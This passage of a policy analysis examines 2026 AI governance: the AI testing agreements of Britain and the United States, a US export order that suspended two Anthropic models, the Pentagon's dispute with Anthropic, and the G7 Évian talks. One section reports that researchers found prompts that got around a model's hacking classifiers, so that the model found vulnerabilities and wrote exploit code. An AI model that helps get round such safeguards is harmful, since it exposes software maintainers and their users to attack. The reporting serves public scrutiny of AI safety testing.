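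The published texts are more informative about the government's other interests. In each one, the department that houses the testers also explores how the state might use the company's products. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, a project that Anthropic says "builds on" its memorandum. An OpenAI model was already sorting public responses to government consultations when OpenAI signed, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

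The Google DeepMind text deals with conflicts of interest most carefully. It says that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in procurement. That protects rival bidders, but it does not address the worry that a department might go easy on a model it hopes to use, or on a company whose investment it wants. There is no evidence here that UK AISI has done so, and its record of finding faults suggests it has not. Still, none of the four texts contains a safeguard against this, though one would be simple to write.

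### What the tests have changed

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each shortly after the model's release. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI fixed them within a business day, which made the product more secure, although it was already on sale.

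More recent evidence mostly favours UK AISI. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, risks and test results. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found others that nobody can publish, especially in classified tests. It also has a much smaller budget, which AP puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer includes a government loan, which brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million, but still reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

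A list of vulnerabilities shows that the testers found something, but not how the company would have behaved without them, since it might have found the same flaws itself. Readers also can't tell how often testers raised a concern and the company released the model unchanged. Someone would have to publish the testers' advice alongside the company's response for readers to know that.

British access to new models also depended on the US government. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. That month UK AISI published a letter saying no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The administration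 then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* on 11 October.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because a non-binding memorandum gives Britain no remedy when a company withholds a model, and an order from the company's own government might override even a binding contract.

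### Which secrets are worth keeping

The case for secrecy is stronger for model-testing agreements than for most other agreements between AI companies and governments. Anyone who reads a working exploit can use it to break into the affected software until someone repairs the flaw. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, and where it made mistakes, could guide someone trying to build one. Test questions need protection too, because a developer could train its next model on them and make the results meaningless. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, such as an unreleased model's design or launch date, and would hesitate to share a model if rivals could read about it.

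Some of these reasons for secrecy are temporary. A launch date is no longer secret after the launch, and a company can usually describe a software flaw safely once everyone affected has installed the fix. But weapons-related details may stay dangerous for decades.

None of this justifies hiding the agreements themselves. An attacker gains nothing from knowing who signed, how long the agreement lasts, what each side must do, who pays for the tests, or what other business the parties have with each other. Governments have already published several of these facts. NIST named its five partners, and even disclosed that developers hand over models without safeguards and that some testing is classified. DSIT published the length of the agreement with Google DeepMind, a statement on money and a conflict-of-interest clause. These disclosures do not seem to have done any harm.

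Officials can remove sensitive passages from an agreement and release the rest. The five senators proposed much the same thing when they asked for an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". A defender of secrecy could reply that Britain's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published memoranda leave out the detailed terms of testing. Companies might also agree only to weaker obligations if they knew the public would read them, and a voluntary scheme needs their goodwill. That is a fair objection to publishing every technical annex.

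Summaries of results are harder to judge. Suppose CAISI disclosed that a model had helped testers plan a serious cyberattack, that it had warned the company, and that the company had released the model with only minor changes. Criminals might learn which model to try, but not how to carry out the attack. The disclosure would also be the most useful information a legislature could get from the whole arrangement. CAISI used to publish assessments as a civilian agency, and system cards still describe flaws that UK AISI found, so some disclosure of results is possible. The secrecy defence supports editing CAISI's assessments, and perhaps delaying them, but not a general halt to publication.

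The executive branch was the main source of the secrecy in this case, which also fits poorly with the critics' picture of companies bargaining for privacy with a willing government. The White House ordered the halt to publishing, while OpenAI was telling officials that CAISI mattered and should keep its powers. OpenAI had its own reasons, since developers may well prefer a civilian laboratory to security agencies that could slow their releases.

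### The six questions

Five developers made agreements with NIST in the United States, and four developers made agreements with DSIT in Britain. Britain published the general memoranda, and the United States published summaries. Neither set gives the full terms of testers' access.

A voluntary agreement needs little legal authority, which is part of its appeal to both sides, but this also leaves the testing bodies vulnerable to political decisions. Transformer notes that no statute sets out CAISI's current duties, and the White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, though it appears to have more influence within its own government than CAISI does.

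Congress funds CAISI but did not have to approve the agreements. In late June 2026 the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more funding, but a procedural rule barred them from offering amendments that exceeded the appropriations committee's ceiling. The senators who wrote in August also wanted a statute, and argued that an unpredictable, "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models. In Britain the memoranda did not need a vote in Parliament, although the ministers who signed them, Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall, are MPs and answer to Parliament for their department.

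Nobody can enforce the commitments in court. A company that stops cooperating could damage its reputation and displease the government, and in the United States the government's displeasure has become a serious risk.

The people and organizations that would suffer from a missed flaw had no part in any of this. They include the hospitals, banks and software maintainers whose systems a model might help someone attack. Most of the countries they are in have no testing institute of their own. Britain has one, with skilled staff and long-standing ties to the developers, but it still had to wait for the White House to change its mind.

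## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Access returned about 18 days later, after private talks. Three months after the order, it became public that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI, but that was only a request. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried to cut Anthropic off from military business after a contract dispute, the only one of the three cases that led to a court ruling.

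### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

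Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Claude, found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June that the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

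The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the order at 5:21 pm Washington time; Anthropic disables both models |
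| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives send Lutnick 12 questions |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
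| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The meeting on 15 June ended without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, so the settlement burdens ordinary users, who had no say in it.

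### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic posted its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the order. In it, the company complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

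Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including several of its own older ones, could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report, and it says all of them could. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result.

The government has said less. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position is that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment,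 and named CAISI as the body that does such work.

That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but imperfect, and more senior officials wouldn't accept the remaining risk. The government has not published an assessment by CAISI, which might settle the matter.

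### A power written for exports

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

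Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has regularly used these letters to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule.

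Using such a letter against a chatbot is much harder to justify. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and this suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

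The department might argue that access can leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

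The order's reach was also a problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign country, so Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a Canadian accountant.

### The terms of the return

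The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its reasons. An American official confirmed the next day that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained a copy.

Some of the terms for restoring access are public. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organisations only as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to a copy of the letter reported by Axios, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate.

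Lutnick announced the full withdrawal on X on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not do so or if circumstances changed.

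Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. It promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for government research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which promises Lutnick required and which the company volunteered. The protocols' content is also unknown.

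Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Mythos partners, domestic and foreign, could regain access, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but did not say whether this included every foreign partner.

The order also pressured other developers to join the voluntary review scheme that Trump had set up ten days earlier. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 without an order, though Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

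### Questions from Congress and one lawsuit

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick six days after the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the factual basis for the decision and the tests behind it, and asked whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. Finally, they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

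The members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting. It is unclear whether Lutnick answered. In July, Kessler answered one of their points, telling the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but need not approve an is-informed letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Congress could question an official only after the controls had ended, and it took no vote on them.

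Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, filed the lawsuit. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the order was legal.

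The next challenger will face the same difficulty if the government again lifts an order within weeks. The 2018 Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts export-control decisions from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department had no power to act or that it violated the Constitution.

### Users and governments abroad

The order targeted foreigners, but neither they nor their governments took part in the decision. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this gave Britain no say in whether British people could use it. Axios reported that losing Mythos weakened the cyber defences of American allies. The first organisations to regain access were American.

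Businesses with international staff had a less obvious problem, because a foreign employee could use Fable without logging in to it if the company had built the model into an internal tool or an automated coding system. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace all such connections.

The order probably did limited practical damage. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The political effect may last longer. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Their concern was reasonable, and Britain's AI minister gave a milder version of the same warning in October.

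### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It argued that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

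Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. When it did not, he announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026).

Formal letters followed on 4 March, declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes. The company had to challenge them in two courts. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) states that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

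In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the government's stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" and that its real motive appeared to be unlawful retaliation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. Officials had argued that the company might keep backdoor access to Claude after installing it in national security systems, but Lin found that it had no such access. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he declared the company a danger. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

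The appeals court was less sympathetic, and in April it declined to suspend the designation under the second statute. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case was still pending when Lin ruled, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

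OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The full contract does not appear to be public, so it is hard to compare OpenAI's limits on surveillance and weapons with the ones Anthropic had insisted on.

### How a contract becomes policy

Anthropic's two limits were conditions of sale, but they could have had much the same effect as a law. Suppose a statute lets an agency buy location records from commercial data brokers. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the agency could use a model to combine millions of those records to trace where particular people went. A ban on mass domestic surveillance would stop the agency from using that vendor's model for this, even though no legislator had voted for the ban. The two sides could drop the ban at the next renewal without telling the people it had protected.

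The Pentagon's objection has some democratic merit. Americans elect a president but not Anthropic's board, so it is odd for the company to decide what soldiers may do. But the Pentagon's alternative left the decision to its own officials, who would apply statutes, most of which legislators wrote before anyone could analyse records this way.

Lin held that the government could not punish Anthropic for speaking out but remained free to choose another supplier. A department that dislikes one company's limits can therefore look for a company with looser ones. The ruling did not settle who should set the limits, and if the rules on surveillance exist only in contracts, whichever capable vendor is most accommodating will tend to set them.

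### Fast action and later review

A government sometimes has to act before it can prove its case. If a bypass gave any attacker working exploits for unknown flaws, a few days of delay could do serious harm, and ordinary rulemaking takes months. Officials could reasonably stop access first and finish investigating afterwards, even if the danger proved smaller than they had feared.

This defence is much stronger for the first few days of the June order than for the rest. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, the department had time to give the company written reasons and brief Congress in a classified session. After the new classifier was working, the department could have published at least a summary of the evidence.

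In the Pentagon case, officials also invoked national security, but a judge later compared their reasons with the record and found that it did not support them. The June order may well have had a better basis, because it followed a report of a real bypass, and different officials made the decision under a different law. But no independent body has published a review of the evidence for it. Because the order came after the February designation, some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, and Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly.

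Courts can't be relied on to fill this gap, because they may defer to the executive or dismiss the case as moot once the order ends. Congress could instead make such orders expire unless it renews them.

The June order only partly fits the critics' account of companies and governments agreeing on light rules. The government imposed a severe restriction on Anthropic against its will, and it was the company that asked for a "statutory process" with clear and transparent rules. But the two sides then ended the restriction in private, on terms only partly known to the public.

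### The six questions

| Question | The June order | The Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Lutnick, his officials and Anthropic; Amazon's researchers wrote the report behind the order | Hegseth, Trump, Pentagon negotiators and Anthropic; OpenAI made a separate deal |
| What did they publish? | Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's post on the withdrawal; the press obtained the letters | Public statements from both sides, and later the court papers |
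| What legal authority existed? | The 2018 export-control Act and a regulation, though lawyers doubt that they cover remote access | Contract law and two supply-chain statutes; a judge found the use of one illegal |
| What did the legislature do? | Four members wrote to Lutnick and a committee questioned Kessler, but Congress did not vote on the order | It had passed no specific law on the two disputed uses of AI before the talks broke down |
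| Who enforces the result? | The Commerce Department, which can bring the controls back | The parties enforce the contracts; courts can review the designations |
| Who was affected but absent? | Foreign users and governments, and Anthropic's American customers | People whom the military might watch or target with AI |

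## The G7 lunch at Évian and the proposal for a US-led coalition

President Emmanuel Macron invited about a dozen AI executives to lunch with the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit at Évian-les-Bains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both attended, five days after Lutnick's order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. Some of the executives proposed that the United States lead other democracies in setting standards for frontier AI. Évian is the best example for defenders of coalition agreements, who point out that elected leaders take part in them.

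### Who attended, and how the public knows what they said

The theme of the lunch was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The other six G7 leaders and the heads of the European Commission and the European Council also attended. Macron had also invited the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea.

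Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were the best-known executives. Meta, Salesforce, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also sent senior people. The other five companies were smaller: Black Forest Labs from Germany, Synthesia from Britain, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Sarvam AI from India. Every G7 country therefore had at least one company at the lunch. Nobody from a trade union, a consumer group, a human rights organisation or a university appears on the published guest lists. Nobody came on behalf of a parliament either, although several of the prime ministers are members of their own parliaments.

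Reporters could not attend the lunch, so the public knows about it only from speeches that some participants released, quotations that journalists confirmed, and anonymous sources. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays the fullest anonymous account, which three people gave to CNBC.

| Speaker | What he said or proposed | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
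| Altman | An international forum for testing standards and risk analysis | OpenAI released excerpts |
| Hassabis | A US-led standards body that works with other democracies | Axios confirmed the quotation |
| Amodei | Democracies should "resist the temptation to splinter" | Axios confirmed the quotation |
| Amodei and Hassabis | A US-led coalition to shape international rules | Two unnamed people |
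| Amodei | Structured access to models, and a chip trade that excludes China | One unnamed person |
| Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister | The United States could lead such a coalition | Two unnamed people |
| Narendra Modi, India's prime minister | Broad access to models for democracies, and common standards | The Indian government published the speech |

The most consequential proposals are the least well sourced. Anthropic declined to comment on the meeting, and Carney's office did not immediately reply to CNBC.

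Leaders speak more frankly in private, which is a reason to keep some diplomacy closed. But none of the reported conversation involved the kind of secret that model testers handle, such as a working exploit. India published Modi's full speech the day he gave it, with no apparent harm.

### What the executives proposed

Amodei's reported plan was the broadest. Coalition members would cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, which generally means a developer or government decides who may use a model and on what conditions. They would trade chips and critical components among themselves and leave China out. They would also cooperate on intelligence and on countering the use of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism.

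These parts would give the members very different amounts of influence. A few American companies, and the US government as their regulator, control access to most frontier models, so the other members would mostly be customers. The chip trade depends on more countries. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan was not at the lunch, and the Netherlands was represented only through EU officials.

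The United States was also already running a group for chip supply chains, called Pax Silica. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. About a week after the lunch, ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, while Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. Amodei's idea would in effect have added AI models to an arrangement that governments were already building for hardware.

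Amodei wanted the US government in charge even though it had just shut down his products. One possible explanation is that agreed rules on access would have made another order like Lutnick's less likely, or at least easier to predict. They would also have helped Anthropic sell abroad. One anonymous summary isn't enough for an outsider to separate the two motives.

Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body", ideally one that cooperates closely with other democracies. A standard here is an agreed written method, such as one for measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has to follow it until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The remarks Axios published leave open who would vote on the standards, who would pay for the body, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

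Altman described a forum that would agree on globally accepted standards for testing, supply impartial expert analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give nations a place to cooperate. In the excerpt, he does not put any country in charge. Afterwards, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States would lead the process, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). He also said that creating standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

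Fable and Mythos were still offline when Lehane made the second remark, and governments had just learned how quickly Washington could cut off their access. If a country can keep its access by adopting American-led standards, it has a strong reason to adopt them, whatever it thinks of their content. Lehane may have meant only that shared standards would reassure American officials, but other countries would face much the same pressure.

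### Would the other leaders follow Washington?

Lehane also said that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that the United States could take the lead. A company executive was therefore telling the press what heads of government had accepted in a closed meeting. Carney is the only one of those leaders CNBC's sources named as agreeing. According to Financial Express, he spoke publicly that day about reducing dependence on a few AI providers and warned that countries would be making a mistake if they did not learn from the recent disruption. The two views are consistent, since a country can accept American leadership on standards and still want to buy models from several providers.

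Macron objected more openly. He thought it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports his argument that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was milder, praising American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and arguing that both sides would gain if Europe used the best ones.

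At his closing press conference, Macron (2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*) said the leaders had agreed on a "platform" through which a number of democracies would jointly write common standards and share what they learned about security. He said ministers would finalise it in September, and he did not mention American leadership. Trump made no commitment in calling the meeting "excellent" and AI "the biggest thing ever".

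Cohere's Aidan Gomez probably described the lunch most accurately when he told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something." That consensus could fit either a French platform of equals or an American-led standards body. A published summary of the discussion would have shown whether the leaders had chosen between them or left with different impressions.

The disagreement over leadership persisted in September. On a visit to New York, Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, proposed a single set of global AI principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He might still accept a smaller US-led group, but it is unclear whether the United States was willing to lead the coalition, as the executives' plan required.

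### What the leaders signed

The G7 leaders adopted nine texts at Évian, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. Frontier AI gets one paragraph, on the second page of an economic communiqué, G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it the leaders make three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, together with financial supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies.
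- The G7's group of cyber experts should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups should talk to each other more.

The paragraph includes no coalition, standards body, testing forum or trusted-partners scheme, and it sets no deadlines. A G7 communiqué cannot legally bind members, however strongly it is worded. Elsewhere in the same text, the leaders call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but they are referring to energy and other commodities, not to Lutnick's order.

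The leaders were more specific about children. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) asks chatbot providers to switch on safety settings for young users by default, with parental controls and ways to check a user's age. It also tells G7 ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The call is as voluntary as the other text, but a parent or journalist could at least check in December whether a particular chatbot had done these things, which would not be possible with wording like "further discuss".

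As Tanner and colleagues point out, none of the leaders' texts mentions the Hiroshima Process, although version 2.0 of its reporting framework had come out only a month earlier. The leaders neither strengthened nor endorsed the G7's existing code of conduct at Évian, while company executives proposed new bodies to do related work.

These texts show that the coalition was not G7 policy when the summit ended, whatever individual leaders had told the executives. The texts alone are not a fair basis for judging the lunch, because sherpas negotiate communiqués over months and the executives' proposals were a few hours old.

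### The "trusted partners" scheme

For other governments, regaining access to the models was more urgent than standards. On 15 June, at the summit's opening dinner, representatives of several countries spoke to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Three diplomats described the idea to Reuters anonymously, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The Financial Times reported it first.

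Under the proposal, Washington would approve a limited number of countries or companies to use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Mythos is valuable for this because it is good at finding flaws in code, which a hospital or power company could then repair before anyone attacks. A White House official confirmed only that the administration had an open line of communication with its allies.

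Before the order, Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. After weeks of talks, it offered access to the EU in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The scheme would therefore have restored some of the access the allies had just lost, but the US government would have chosen the recipients instead of Anthropic choosing them.

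Neither way of choosing is very democratic, because a company answers to its owners and the US government answers to Americans. The government could at least publish its criteria and grant a right of appeal, but no such terms for the scheme became public.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase when it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but the organisations he approved were American. He withdrew the controls four days later, which removed the immediate reason for a G7 scheme.

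The proposed coalition does not appear to have got beyond talks. Instead, allies faced a series of separate decisions in Washington, such as the request, later dropped, that developers withhold new models from UK AISI. A senior American official defended reviewing models at home first as "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or the companies had applied it unevenly. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the American testing framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

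A formal scheme would have been better for the allies than this. Even a short list of partners chosen by Washington would have let a government know in advance whether its hospitals could rely on a model, and given parliaments something definite to ask about.

### What it means that the leaders were elected

The G7 leaders at the lunch all owed their positions to elections. Trump and Macron won presidential elections, and the other five lead governments that depend on an elected parliament. The two EU presidents have a less direct mandate, since national leaders choose the president of the European Council and nominate the president of the Commission, whom the European Parliament then elects.

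This mandate is stronger than any company executive's, and it covers a conversation about AI. Presidents and prime ministers conduct foreign policy, and nobody expects them to ask a legislature before they meet a businessman. But voters can punish a leader for a bad agreement only if they learn what the leader agreed to. They can learn this from a published text or from questions in parliament, and the Évian summit produced no text on the coalition.

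Parliamentary questions may add little, as happened in Britain. Keir Starmer attended the lunch as prime minister and announced his resignation five days later. His deputy, David Lammy, who had not been at the summit, reported on it to the House of Commons that afternoon. His statement in Hansard, Parliament's official record, mentions AI only in a sentence about £1.3 billion of French and Indian investment in clean energy and AI, and does not mention the lunch. The leader of the opposition complained that Lammy was reporting on a meeting he had missed, then turned to defence and to who was governing the country. The Liberal Democrat leader asked about Ukraine, the Middle East and Europe. In the House of Lords the next day, the opening speeches recorded in Hansard's *G7 Summit* (2026) did not mention the lunch either.

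Parliament had a chance to ask what Starmer had told the executives, but the party leaders did not take it. They had good reasons, since a prime minister had just resigned and there was a war in Ukraine and a fragile ceasefire in Lebanon. Even so, legislators share some of the blame for weak scrutiny with the people who kept the talks private, though they had very little information because no official document mentioned the proposal.

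Trump, as the coalition's proposed leader, and Macron, as the summit's host, mattered most to the plan. Neither takes questions in his national legislature as a prime minister does. They can send ministers to answer for them, but a minister who did not attend the lunch can only pass on what the president chooses to share.

Starmer's departure shows another weakness of private understandings. If he gave the other leaders any assurance about a coalition, his successor, Burnham, inherited it without a written text, and British voters have no way to know whether he kept it.

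The defence is much weaker for people outside the G7 because, as Scharpf points out, democracy assumes that the people who make a decision also live with it. Suppose a hospital in Nigeria wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in its patient records system. Under the trusted-partners idea, American officials would decide whether Nigeria, or the hospital, counted as trusted. Even if all those officials answered to an elected president, Nigerians would have had no vote in the election.

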